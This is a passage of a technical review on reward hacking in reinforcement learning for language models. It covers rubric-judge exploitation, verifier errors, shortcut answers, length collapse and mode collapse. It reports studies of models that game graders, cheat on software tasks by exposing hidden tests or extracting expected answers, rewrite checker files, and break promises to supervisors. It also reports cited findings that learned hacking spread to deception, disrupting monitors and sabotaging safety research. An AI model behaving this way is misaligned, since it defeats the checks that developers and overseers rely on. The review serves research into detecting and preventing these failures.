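$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, and a response meets all but the important one. Its reward is 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. An ordinary answer check is the special case with a single criterion.

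Judging each criterion separately would take 112 to 320 calls for a group of 16 rollouts. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10 for each rollout, which needs only 16 calls and worked better overall. Writing rubrics by hand is slow, so they had language models write them from reference answers.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One set of runs used 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested the policies on other HealthBench prompts:

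| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone gained almost as much as a rubric alone, and combining them worked best. HealthBench scores responses with rubrics, so it favours policies trained on rubrics. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the finished policies, so part of the 31% relative gain that the abstract reports for HealthBench may come from policies learning to write what that judge scores highly. On GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice science questions give a judge little influence over the score, the relative gain was at most 7%.

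### Separating verifier errors from rubric errors

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tested how far policies exploit two verifiers, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A rubric reward can fail because the verifier credits criteria that the response does not meet, or because the rubric omits something important. They looked for the first kind of failure by having a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same responses with the same rubrics, and for the second by having the panel compare responses without the rubric.

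They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, once with each verifier. The panel never supplied a reward. Every 25 iterations, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the training verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. They call this share the *exploitation rate*. If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it excludes any credit that even one panel member accepts.

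| Verifier and domain | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate | Growth in response length | Change in quality, judged without rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
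| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's reward levelled off. HealthBench scores showed the same difference for the medical policies. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini's mistakes at similar rates, and both rates grew similarly during training.

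The two verifiers differ much less when grading fixed responses. Measured against experts' labels, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of about 80, the same as the panel members, while GPT-4o-mini had 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Despite this gap of only four to six points, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving and the one trained with GPT-4o-mini got worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a verifier wrongly credited a response with meeting a criterion. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them, for example by giving a dose without its maximum. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the response had only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the response covered the right topic or a related idea but did not make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B,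 but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both models.

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also propose a measure that needs only the policy. The *self-internalization gap* compares how likely the policy is to write a rubric-guided response with and without seeing the rubric $C$:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi(y|x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

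The policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The software then recalculates the probability of each response with the rubric removed. If the typical probability per token is 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap is $\ln(0.45/0.60)$, or about −0.29. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

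Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training verifier's reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. In medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, while stopping at the verifier's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

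With the rubric in its instructions, the untrained policy scored 0.75 on medical prompts, higher than any trained checkpoint scored without the rubric. Training therefore taught the policy only part of what it could already do when told what to include. Measuring this gap can't reveal flaws in the rubric itself, because rubric-guided responses are the target.

### Why a stronger verifier did not fix an incomplete rubric

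In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, a panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on criteria for what a response should contain and only 8.6% on criteria for whether its claims were true or something undesirable was absent. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down slightly from 51.6%. Responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

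The four-criterion example shows why accurate verification isn't enough. The response that scored 0.76 could add the missing point along with three false statements. Even with a perfect verifier, its score would rise to 1.0 unless the pitfall criterion covered those statements. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than to list all the ways it could mislead.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a more balanced rubric. They also ran each configuration only once. Their rubric-free comparison was not entirely neutral, since they told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. These instructions probably increased the preference for the original policy, but they do not explain the false claims themselves.

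### How a small bias grew into a habit

A flaw in the reward can also be as small as favoring a particular word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases still looked harmless, but later models mentioned the creatures more often.

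OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Responses with this personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without it. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI then compared responses to the same training problems with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for responses that contained these words.

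A slight preference can have a large effect when training applies it repeatedly. If each update raises the odds of a word by 1%, 500 updates raise them about 145-fold. The habit also spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Some of the model's responses then became examples for supervised training, which made the habit stronger in later models.

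OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to its coding tool, Codex. The company doesn't report how much higher the rewards were or describe a comparison run without the biased reward, so its explanation is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

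*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in a controlled experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature: particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or praise for itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On an instruction-following dataset, the exploitation began at around step 116 for words, 301 for format and 478 for self-praise.

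The policy learned to exploit a bias toward a feature sooner when responses with that feature already tended to be good, because ordinary rewards then made the feature more common. Egashira and colleagues found something similar for planted triggers, and creature metaphors in playful answers may have spread the same way. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

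### Ensembles, updated judges and reference answers

Model judges have other documented biases: they tend to favour long or flattering responses, responses from their own model family, and responses in a particular position in a pair, whether first or second. Position bias is the easiest to correct. Mahmoud and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. Responses with almost no useful content can also score well, as the self-praising refusals did. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites work that made judges accept fewer bad responses by augmenting their training data.

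An ensemble of judges from different model families should reduce the effect of each judge's preference for its own family's responses, and of other errors the judges don't share. If three judges each wrongly accept 5% of failed criteria and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept the same failed criterion only about once in 8,000 cases. If they make identical mistakes, the rate stays at 5%. Requiring all three to agree also increases wrong rejections. If each judge independently rejects 5% of the criteria that a response does meet, the ensemble rejects 14%.

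The evidence suggests that judges share many mistakes. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B failed in the same ways, and responses that exploited a small Qwen judge also fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Using an ensemble doesn't correct a rubric's flaws either, since the frontier panel preferred the worse medical policy when it graded with a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only for measurement, so they didn't test how well a policy would learn from it.

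Developers can also update the judge as the policy changes. DeepSeek alternated between improving its proof verifier and improving the policy, and used extra computation to label proofs that had become harder to check. This is more thorough than adding a rule against each new trick, an approach that Liu, Yu and colleagues tried without success. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific errors and revising rubrics during training, but tested neither.

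Any such remedy could appear to work only because it slows training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this by tracking the full rubric reward on the training domain. Every 20 steps, it also has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses to unfamiliar prompts. The warning sign is a growing difference between their scores, since a constant difference may only mean that one judge is stricter.

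Reference answers have the clearest measured benefit. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, they raised the HealthBench score from 23.9% to 31.7% without a rubric and from 32.0% to 35.9% with one. They give the judge facts to compare, but they limit what the model can learn from the reward. Under the CompassMax rule, once every rollout in a group is at least as good as the reference, all of them earn 1 and the group provides no training signal, even if some are much better than others.

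## Reward hacking by reasoning models

Reward hacking usually starts by chance. The policy occasionally writes a response that the scorer rates too highly, and training makes similar responses more common. This requires only some chance of writing such a response, not a plan or any knowledge of the scorer. GRPO reinforces these responses most strongly on hard problems, where such a response is often the only rollout in its group to receive a reward.

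### Over-optimization of a learned reward

*Over-optimization* means raising the measured reward so far that true quality starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it for RLHF with GPT-3 models. Because human labels were too expensive, a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model defined the true reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels, then used each smaller model's scores to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy.

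They plotted true reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. True reward rises at first, peaks and then falls, while the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising. If the formula holds far enough, the policy loses its entire gain by the time $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Larger reward models and more training data both led to higher true reward.

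Random scoring noise can't explain the fall. If each score is the true reward plus independent noise, choosing high-scoring responses still selects better ones on average. When the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that a falling curve requires some other kind of error, or noise that violates these assumptions. Systematic errors, which the policy can learn to trigger, are one such kind of error.

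A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier along the curve, much as ending the run sooner would have, and did not improve the curve itself. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The gold model was also a learned scorer, so the experiment measures disagreement between two reward models, not harm to users.

Policies trained on model judges and rubrics have since shown the same rise and fall. Answer checkers used to train reasoning models may accept only a few specific wrong answers. This raises a different question, which is whether training increases those answers' share of accepted responses or leaves it the same as in the base model.

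### Whether training inherits hacks or amplifies them

In theory, training with a KL penalty only inherits them. The policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so it multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a problem by the same factor. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time. With a very weak penalty, these become 75% and 25%. The wrong answer is more common than before, but it still makes up a quarter of accepted responses.

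Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, explain why real training departs from this. Each update changes weights that the policy uses for every problem, so rewarding an answer on one problem affects its probability on others. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts that the checker accepts. Before any division by the standard deviation, an accepted wrong answer has an advantage of $1-q$, and the same answer has an advantage of $-q$ on a problem where the checker rejects it. If the checker accepts it on a share $u$ of problems, the average is

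$$u(1-q) - (1-u)q = u - q$$

With $q$ = 0.5, an answer that the checker accepts on 90% of problems gets an average push of +0.4, and one accepted on 2% gets −0.48. As the policy improves, $q$ rises, so training can amplify a wrong answer early and suppress it later. This simple calculation assumes that the policy gives the answer equally often on every problem and that all problems affect each other equally. In practice, the important quantity is how often the answer earns a reward when the policy gives it.

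Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker always accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its error rate stayed fixed while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start of training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted responses. After training, they made up 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% with separate wrong answers and 84.0% with a shared one.

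The 16.0% is an average of ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median was below the starting value. With three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own parameters, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference. The model is tiny, but the result supports the earlier explanation of why Zhang's weak tests did little harm while Egashira and colleagues' planted triggers did a lot.

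### Listing cases instead of stating a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a trick that works on every problem where a model must give the shortest logical rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. Each problem lists the trains, their cars and their directions. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A correct answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car." The trick is to write "train0 goes east, train1 goes west," which is true but contains no rule.

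A checker that applies the answer to the same trains accepts both the red-car rule and the list of train names. Helff and colleagues call this *extensional verification*, because it tests only whether the answer labels the given examples correctly. They added a second check, *isomorphic verification*, which renames every train and car but keeps colours and other attributes. The red-car rule still works when train0 becomes t1, but the list fails because it refers to a name that no longer exists. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. This test needs only the model's final answer, so researchers can use it on models whose weights and reasoning are private.

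They gave each model 1,000 problems in four tiers of difficulty:

| Model | Hardest tier solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32B | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3, 32B and 7B | 2% and 0% | 0 |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | 2–7% | 0 |
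| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three other OpenAI chat models | 0–14% | 0 |

More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the problems. Some answers listed the eastbound trains openly. Others, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1," looked like rules but named particular cars, so a person skimming the answers could easily miss the shortcut.

The table only partly supports the paper's claim that RLVR causes the shortcuts. Two of the three Olmo models never used a shortcut despite RLVR training, and the paper only presumes which OpenAI models had such training. A closer comparison is between Olmo 3.1 and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which had the same setup but less RLVR. Olmo 3.1 used 13 shortcuts and Olmo 3 used none, which is a small difference. Reasoning effort also matters separately from training, since GPT-5 mini went from 0 shortcuts to 83 when it had more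 computation for each answer.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps with the same recipe, one with extensional verification and the other with isomorphic verification. In the copy trained with extensional verification, the rewards under both types of verification rose together until about step 250. The extensional reward then kept rising while the isomorphic reward levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the copy trained with isomorphic verification, the two rewards stayed together throughout.

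This shows that training with a weak checker can lead a model to learn shortcuts it would not otherwise have learned. However, the evidence comes from one run per checker on one kind of puzzle, and the renaming test catches only answers that depend on names. An answer that described each eastbound train by all its attributes would pass both checks without stating the general rule.

### Length penalties and collapsed reasoning

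Developers can also cause trouble by adding a second goal to an accurate check. Long reasoning is expensive, so some recipes reward short responses. One simple version is

$$r = c - 0.3\,\frac{\ell}{L}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $L$ is the maximum. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, with groups of 16 rollouts and a maximum of 8,192 tokens. By step 400, the average response to a MATH-500 problem had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 3,279, and accuracy had slipped only from 88.8% to 86.8%. By step 1,200, responses averaged 561 tokens and accuracy was 68.0%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 30% to zero.

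During the collapse, the average reward on MATH-500, calculated from the formula, fell from about 0.75 at step 400 to 0.66 at step 1,200. The policy was therefore not exploiting the reward successfully, and the collapse more likely came from how GRPO turns rewards into updates.

When every rollout in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only in the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's weight. In a group of two, the shorter wrong response gets an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1, whether the weight is 0.3 or 0.001. (Lee and colleagues' equation gives a size of exactly 1, although they describe the advantage as growing without limit as the lengths become similar.) On a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and training on these groups pushes the policy toward shorter wrong answers.

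The researchers then tested length terms on wrong answers more directly by varying only the weight of those terms. In every run below, correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short.

| Weight on wrong answers | Accuracy after 1,200 steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

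These runs are weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that penalizing the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse. One of the two runs without that penalty collapsed just as badly. For the other three runs, the printed formula subtracts the most from short wrong answers, which should encourage longer ones, but Lee and colleagues assume it encourages shorter ones. If the formula is right, the bonus for short correct answers is a more likely cause.

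Their own method gives the bonus only to correct answers, adjusts the token budget to the current length of correct answers, and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. It reached 88.4% accuracy with responses of 2,134 tokens. GRPO with no length term also shortened responses, to 4,091 tokens, and kept accuracy at 88.8%, so the method's advantage is the further reduction in length.

Other work finds that length terms need care. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalizes long correct answers less on hard problems, and penalizes wrong answers only when they come close to the maximum length. Length can also collapse without a penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO. When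 the researchers removed the length penalty from their own rubric-based method, responses grew uncontrollably.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Short answers and lists of trains are harmless in themselves. It would be more serious if a model rewarded for cheating learned a general habit from it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to Rogero's overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), they found that learning to reward hack drastically increased other unintended behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research.

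Later RLHF removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only casual chats could have concluded that the problem was gone. The result describes what happens after a model has learned to hack and doesn't establish how often ordinary training leads to hacking.

One explanation is that such a model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure this directly. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about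 what the grader rewards.

They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who prefer for-loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate an example. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used comprehensions:

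$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader prefers them}) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{users prefer them})$$

Here $R$ is the rate of comprehensions and $\text{logit}\,R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive value means the model follows the grader more than the users. The opposing preference is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preference might generalize it to users.

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Gaps within pairs that did not include the grader changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

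They also tested honesty with a task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can complete the job only by breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task completed.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
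|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the fine-tuning as after it, so the documents about completion hardly changed its behaviour. The large effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. These results suggest that the late checkpoint would be honest mainly where it expected honesty to earn a reward.

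Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained until they cheated by editing unit tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned unit tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

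The method has worked only partly on known cases. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified all three correctly on short Python tasks, but on three other evaluations the user-pleasing version appeared to favour the grader slightly. The team also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. The trend over training comes from a single run and mostly short tasks, and the figures do not apply to the released version of o3.

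### Whether more capable models hack more

A stronger model can find more ways to exploit the reward, but it can also solve more tasks without them. The oldest evidence suggested that these two effects roughly cancel out. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy for both.

Newer comparisons conflict on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor found that they do, except within the GPT family. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that measures whether models exploit test cases, found the same pattern except among Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, found that more capable models hacked less. In the train puzzles, GPT-5 used far fewer shortcuts than its smaller versions.

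Differences in task difficulty may explain much of this disagreement. Rogero describes another benchmark where models that do not hack on standard tasks may start again on harder versions. If models hack mainly when they get stuck, a stronger model will seem less prone to hacking on any fixed set of tasks, until it is given tasks that are hard enough for it. Comparing models at equal success rates would test this better than comparing them on the same tasks.

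The most prominent recent case involves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model near the frontier. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently, tested Sol in June on its suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

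The cheating made Sol's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

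METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It did not publish the cheating rate. The result shows that a very capable model can cheat often, but not how much of the cheating is due to capability and how much to OpenAI's training.

Other researchers have struggled to produce reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable checkers. The group used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some apparent hacks were just buggy programs that passed incomplete tests.

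The group then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested the models on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Studies that train only Qwen models may therefore underestimate how easily other models learn to hack.

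### Better checks, flatter optima and changed prompts

Telling a model not to cheat often fails. In a 2025 test by METR that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of attempts, both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. When asked to use only the methods that the task's designer intended, it hacked in 95% of attempts.

The evidence is stronger for improving the checker, since isomorphic verification prevented the shortcut in training. The benefit of a correction can depend on which errors it removes as well as how many. Li and colleagues compared two corrections that removed equally many errors, and true accuracy after training differed by up to 38 percentage points. The errors most worth fixing were those the model made on many problems. Developers can look for these before training by sampling the base model's answers.

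Renaming is a good test for logic puzzles because a true rule doesn't depend on names, but many tasks have no test this simple. Rogero finds general agreement that harder-to-exploit environments reduce hacking, but notes that more capable models find more ways to exploit them.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the scorer alone and change the training objective. They argue that hacks often lie at sharp peaks of the measured reward, where a small change in the response would lower the score a lot. A wrong answer might fool a judge only with one particular format, for example. True quality should change more gradually. Their method therefore penalizes steep slopes:

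$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r] - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the expected measured reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The software estimates the effect of the penalty by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, and computing the gradient again.

In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the correct answers. Without the penalty, the gradient grew sharply as the policy began to fool the judge and the policy's true reward collapsed. The penalty prevented this. Ackermann and colleagues report that their method beat a KL penalty whether the rewards came from preference models, rules or model judges. They also find that periodically replacing the reference model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, has a similar effect on the gradient.

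The researchers' theory covers smooth, continuous actions, while language models choose discrete tokens. It also applies only to sharp errors, and they do not claim that the method avoids wrong answers that score well however they are worded. A strong penalty might slow learning too, since Razin and colleagues linked small gradients to slow progress.

Developers can also use a second model to check the written reasoning for signs of hacking, but penalizing those signs during training can teach the policy to keep hacking without showing them.

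*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit what a model learns from the hacking that still happens in training. The training prompt says that the hack is acceptable, so a model that hacks is following its instructions, and the update should strengthen hacking under that prompt rather than in general. In the terms of *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), this cuts the link between the faulty part of the reward and behaviour after deployment. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it limited the spread of misbehaviour better than RLHF did, but they recommend it only as one of several defences.

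*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the idea with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles in which a model could rewrite the file that checked its answer. With the added instruction, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly 100% of training attempts. After the researchers removed the instruction, hacking almost disappeared. However, when nearly every attempt earns its reward by rewriting the checker, training provides almost no signal about how to solve the puzzles.

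The behaviour may also return in situations that developers do not test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three remedies for models that had learned broad misbehaviour from bad training data: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompting. With all three, models could pass standard evaluations and still misbehave when the prompt contained certain cues. In the inoculation experiments, these cues could be hard to predict, so developers can't simply test for all of them.

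## Why training concentrates on few strategies

With a right-or-wrong reward, a policy that repeats one correct solution scores as well as one that spreads its attempts over ten correct ones. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many policies therefore reach the maximum reward, and the objective does not favor any of them.

This indifference is harmful because the update rule and chance in sampling tend to increase the share of whichever correct strategy is already most common.

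### One gradient step with two correct strategies

Suppose a policy solves a problem with strategy A 60% of the time and strategy B 20% of the time, and gives a wrong answer otherwise. Both strategies are always correct. The average reward is 0.8, so each correct strategy has an advantage of +0.2 and the wrong answer has −0.8. A plain gradient step of size 1 changes each logit by the option's probability times its advantage:

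| Option | Probability | Change in logit | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0.600 | +0.12 | 0.641 |
| Strategy B | 0.200 | +0.04 | 0.197 |
| Wrong answer | 0.200 | −0.16 | 0.162 |

A's logit rises three times as much as B's only because the policy uses A three times as often. B's logit rises too, but its probability falls, because A gains more than the wrong answer gives up. In each step, the logarithm of the ratio between A and B grows by

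$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} = \pi_{\text{wrong}}\,(\pi_A - \pi_B)$$

so the leader keeps pulling away as long as the policy still makes mistakes. Repeating the step gives approximately these probabilities:

| Steps | Strategy A | Strategy B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

Between steps 100 and 1,000, accuracy rises by only half a percentage point, but B loses two-thirds of its remaining share.

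The result depends on how the policy's weights determine its probabilities. If each logit changed by the advantage alone, the logits of A and B would both rise by 0.2, and the ratio of their probabilities would stay at 3 to 1. A neural network matches neither case exactly, because the same weights affect all its strategies and its behavior on other problems.

Unequal rewards cause concentration even without this effect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, in an idealized model of learning, a steady advantage for one outcome makes the ratio of its probability to another outcome's grow exponentially. According to the paper, the goal of maximizing expected reward causes this concentration, and insufficient exploration does not fully explain it.

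### What sampling adds

The calculation above uses exact probabilities, but an actual update uses only a few rollouts. A group of eight contains no example of B about 17% of the time. If such a group has six rollouts with A and two wrong answers, the update lowers B's probability from 0.200 to 0.184. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it falls to 0.159. B becomes less likely because A's logit rises and B's does not, even though the group contains no evidence against B.

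Other groups contain more of B than expected and raise its probability. Without the division by the standard deviation, the sampled updates therefore point in the same direction as the exact gradient on average. Sampling noise still matters because it breaks ties. If A and B both start at a probability of 0.4, the exact gradient keeps them equal, but a group with five rollouts of A, one of B and two wrong answers moves them to 0.447 and 0.394. The exact gradient then widens the gap.

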